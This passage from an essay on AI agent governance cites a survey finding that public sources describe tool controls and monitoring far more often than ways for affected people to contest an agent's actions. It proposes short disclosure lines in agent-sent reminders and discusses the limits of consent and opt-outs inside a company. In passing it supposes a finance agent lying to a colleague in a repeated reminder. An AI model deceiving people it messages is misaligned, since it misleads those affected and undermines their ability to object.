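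People can use such a control only if they know it exists. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public sources about agents, including 46 research papers, to see which safeguards they clearly showed. Controls on an agent's use of tools were clear in 40 sources, monitoring records in 37, and a way for people to contest an action in only one. The sample wasn't meant to be representative, and companies may have complaint procedures they don't describe publicly. Still, these counts suggest that developers and researchers have written much more about recording what agents do than about helping the people affected to object.

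Shi and DiFranzo suggest that affected outsiders may need only four things: the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible, and a way to get it corrected. Two lines at the bottom of a reminder could provide all four by saying that the finance agent wrote on behalf of the head of finance, that this is the second and last reminder, and that the colleague can stop the messages or ask for a person. A colleague who stopped the messages would still have to deal with the budget.

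Consent protects people poorly against deception. A colleague who agreed to receive reminders hasn't agreed to be lied to, and if they believe the lie in the fourth message, they have no reason to opt out. An opt-out also comes too late to prevent the first message. Asking strangers for consent beforehand doesn't solve this, because the request is itself an unsolicited message.

Inside a company, rank is the greater obstacle, because the junior employees under the most pressure may be the least likely to opt out. Hiding each person's choice from the head of finance would help, though in a group of six he or she might soon find out. The employer could instead set the same low limit on reminders for everyone and let people ask for more. Junior employees would then be protected without having to ask, and anyone who asked for extra reminders would look conscientious.
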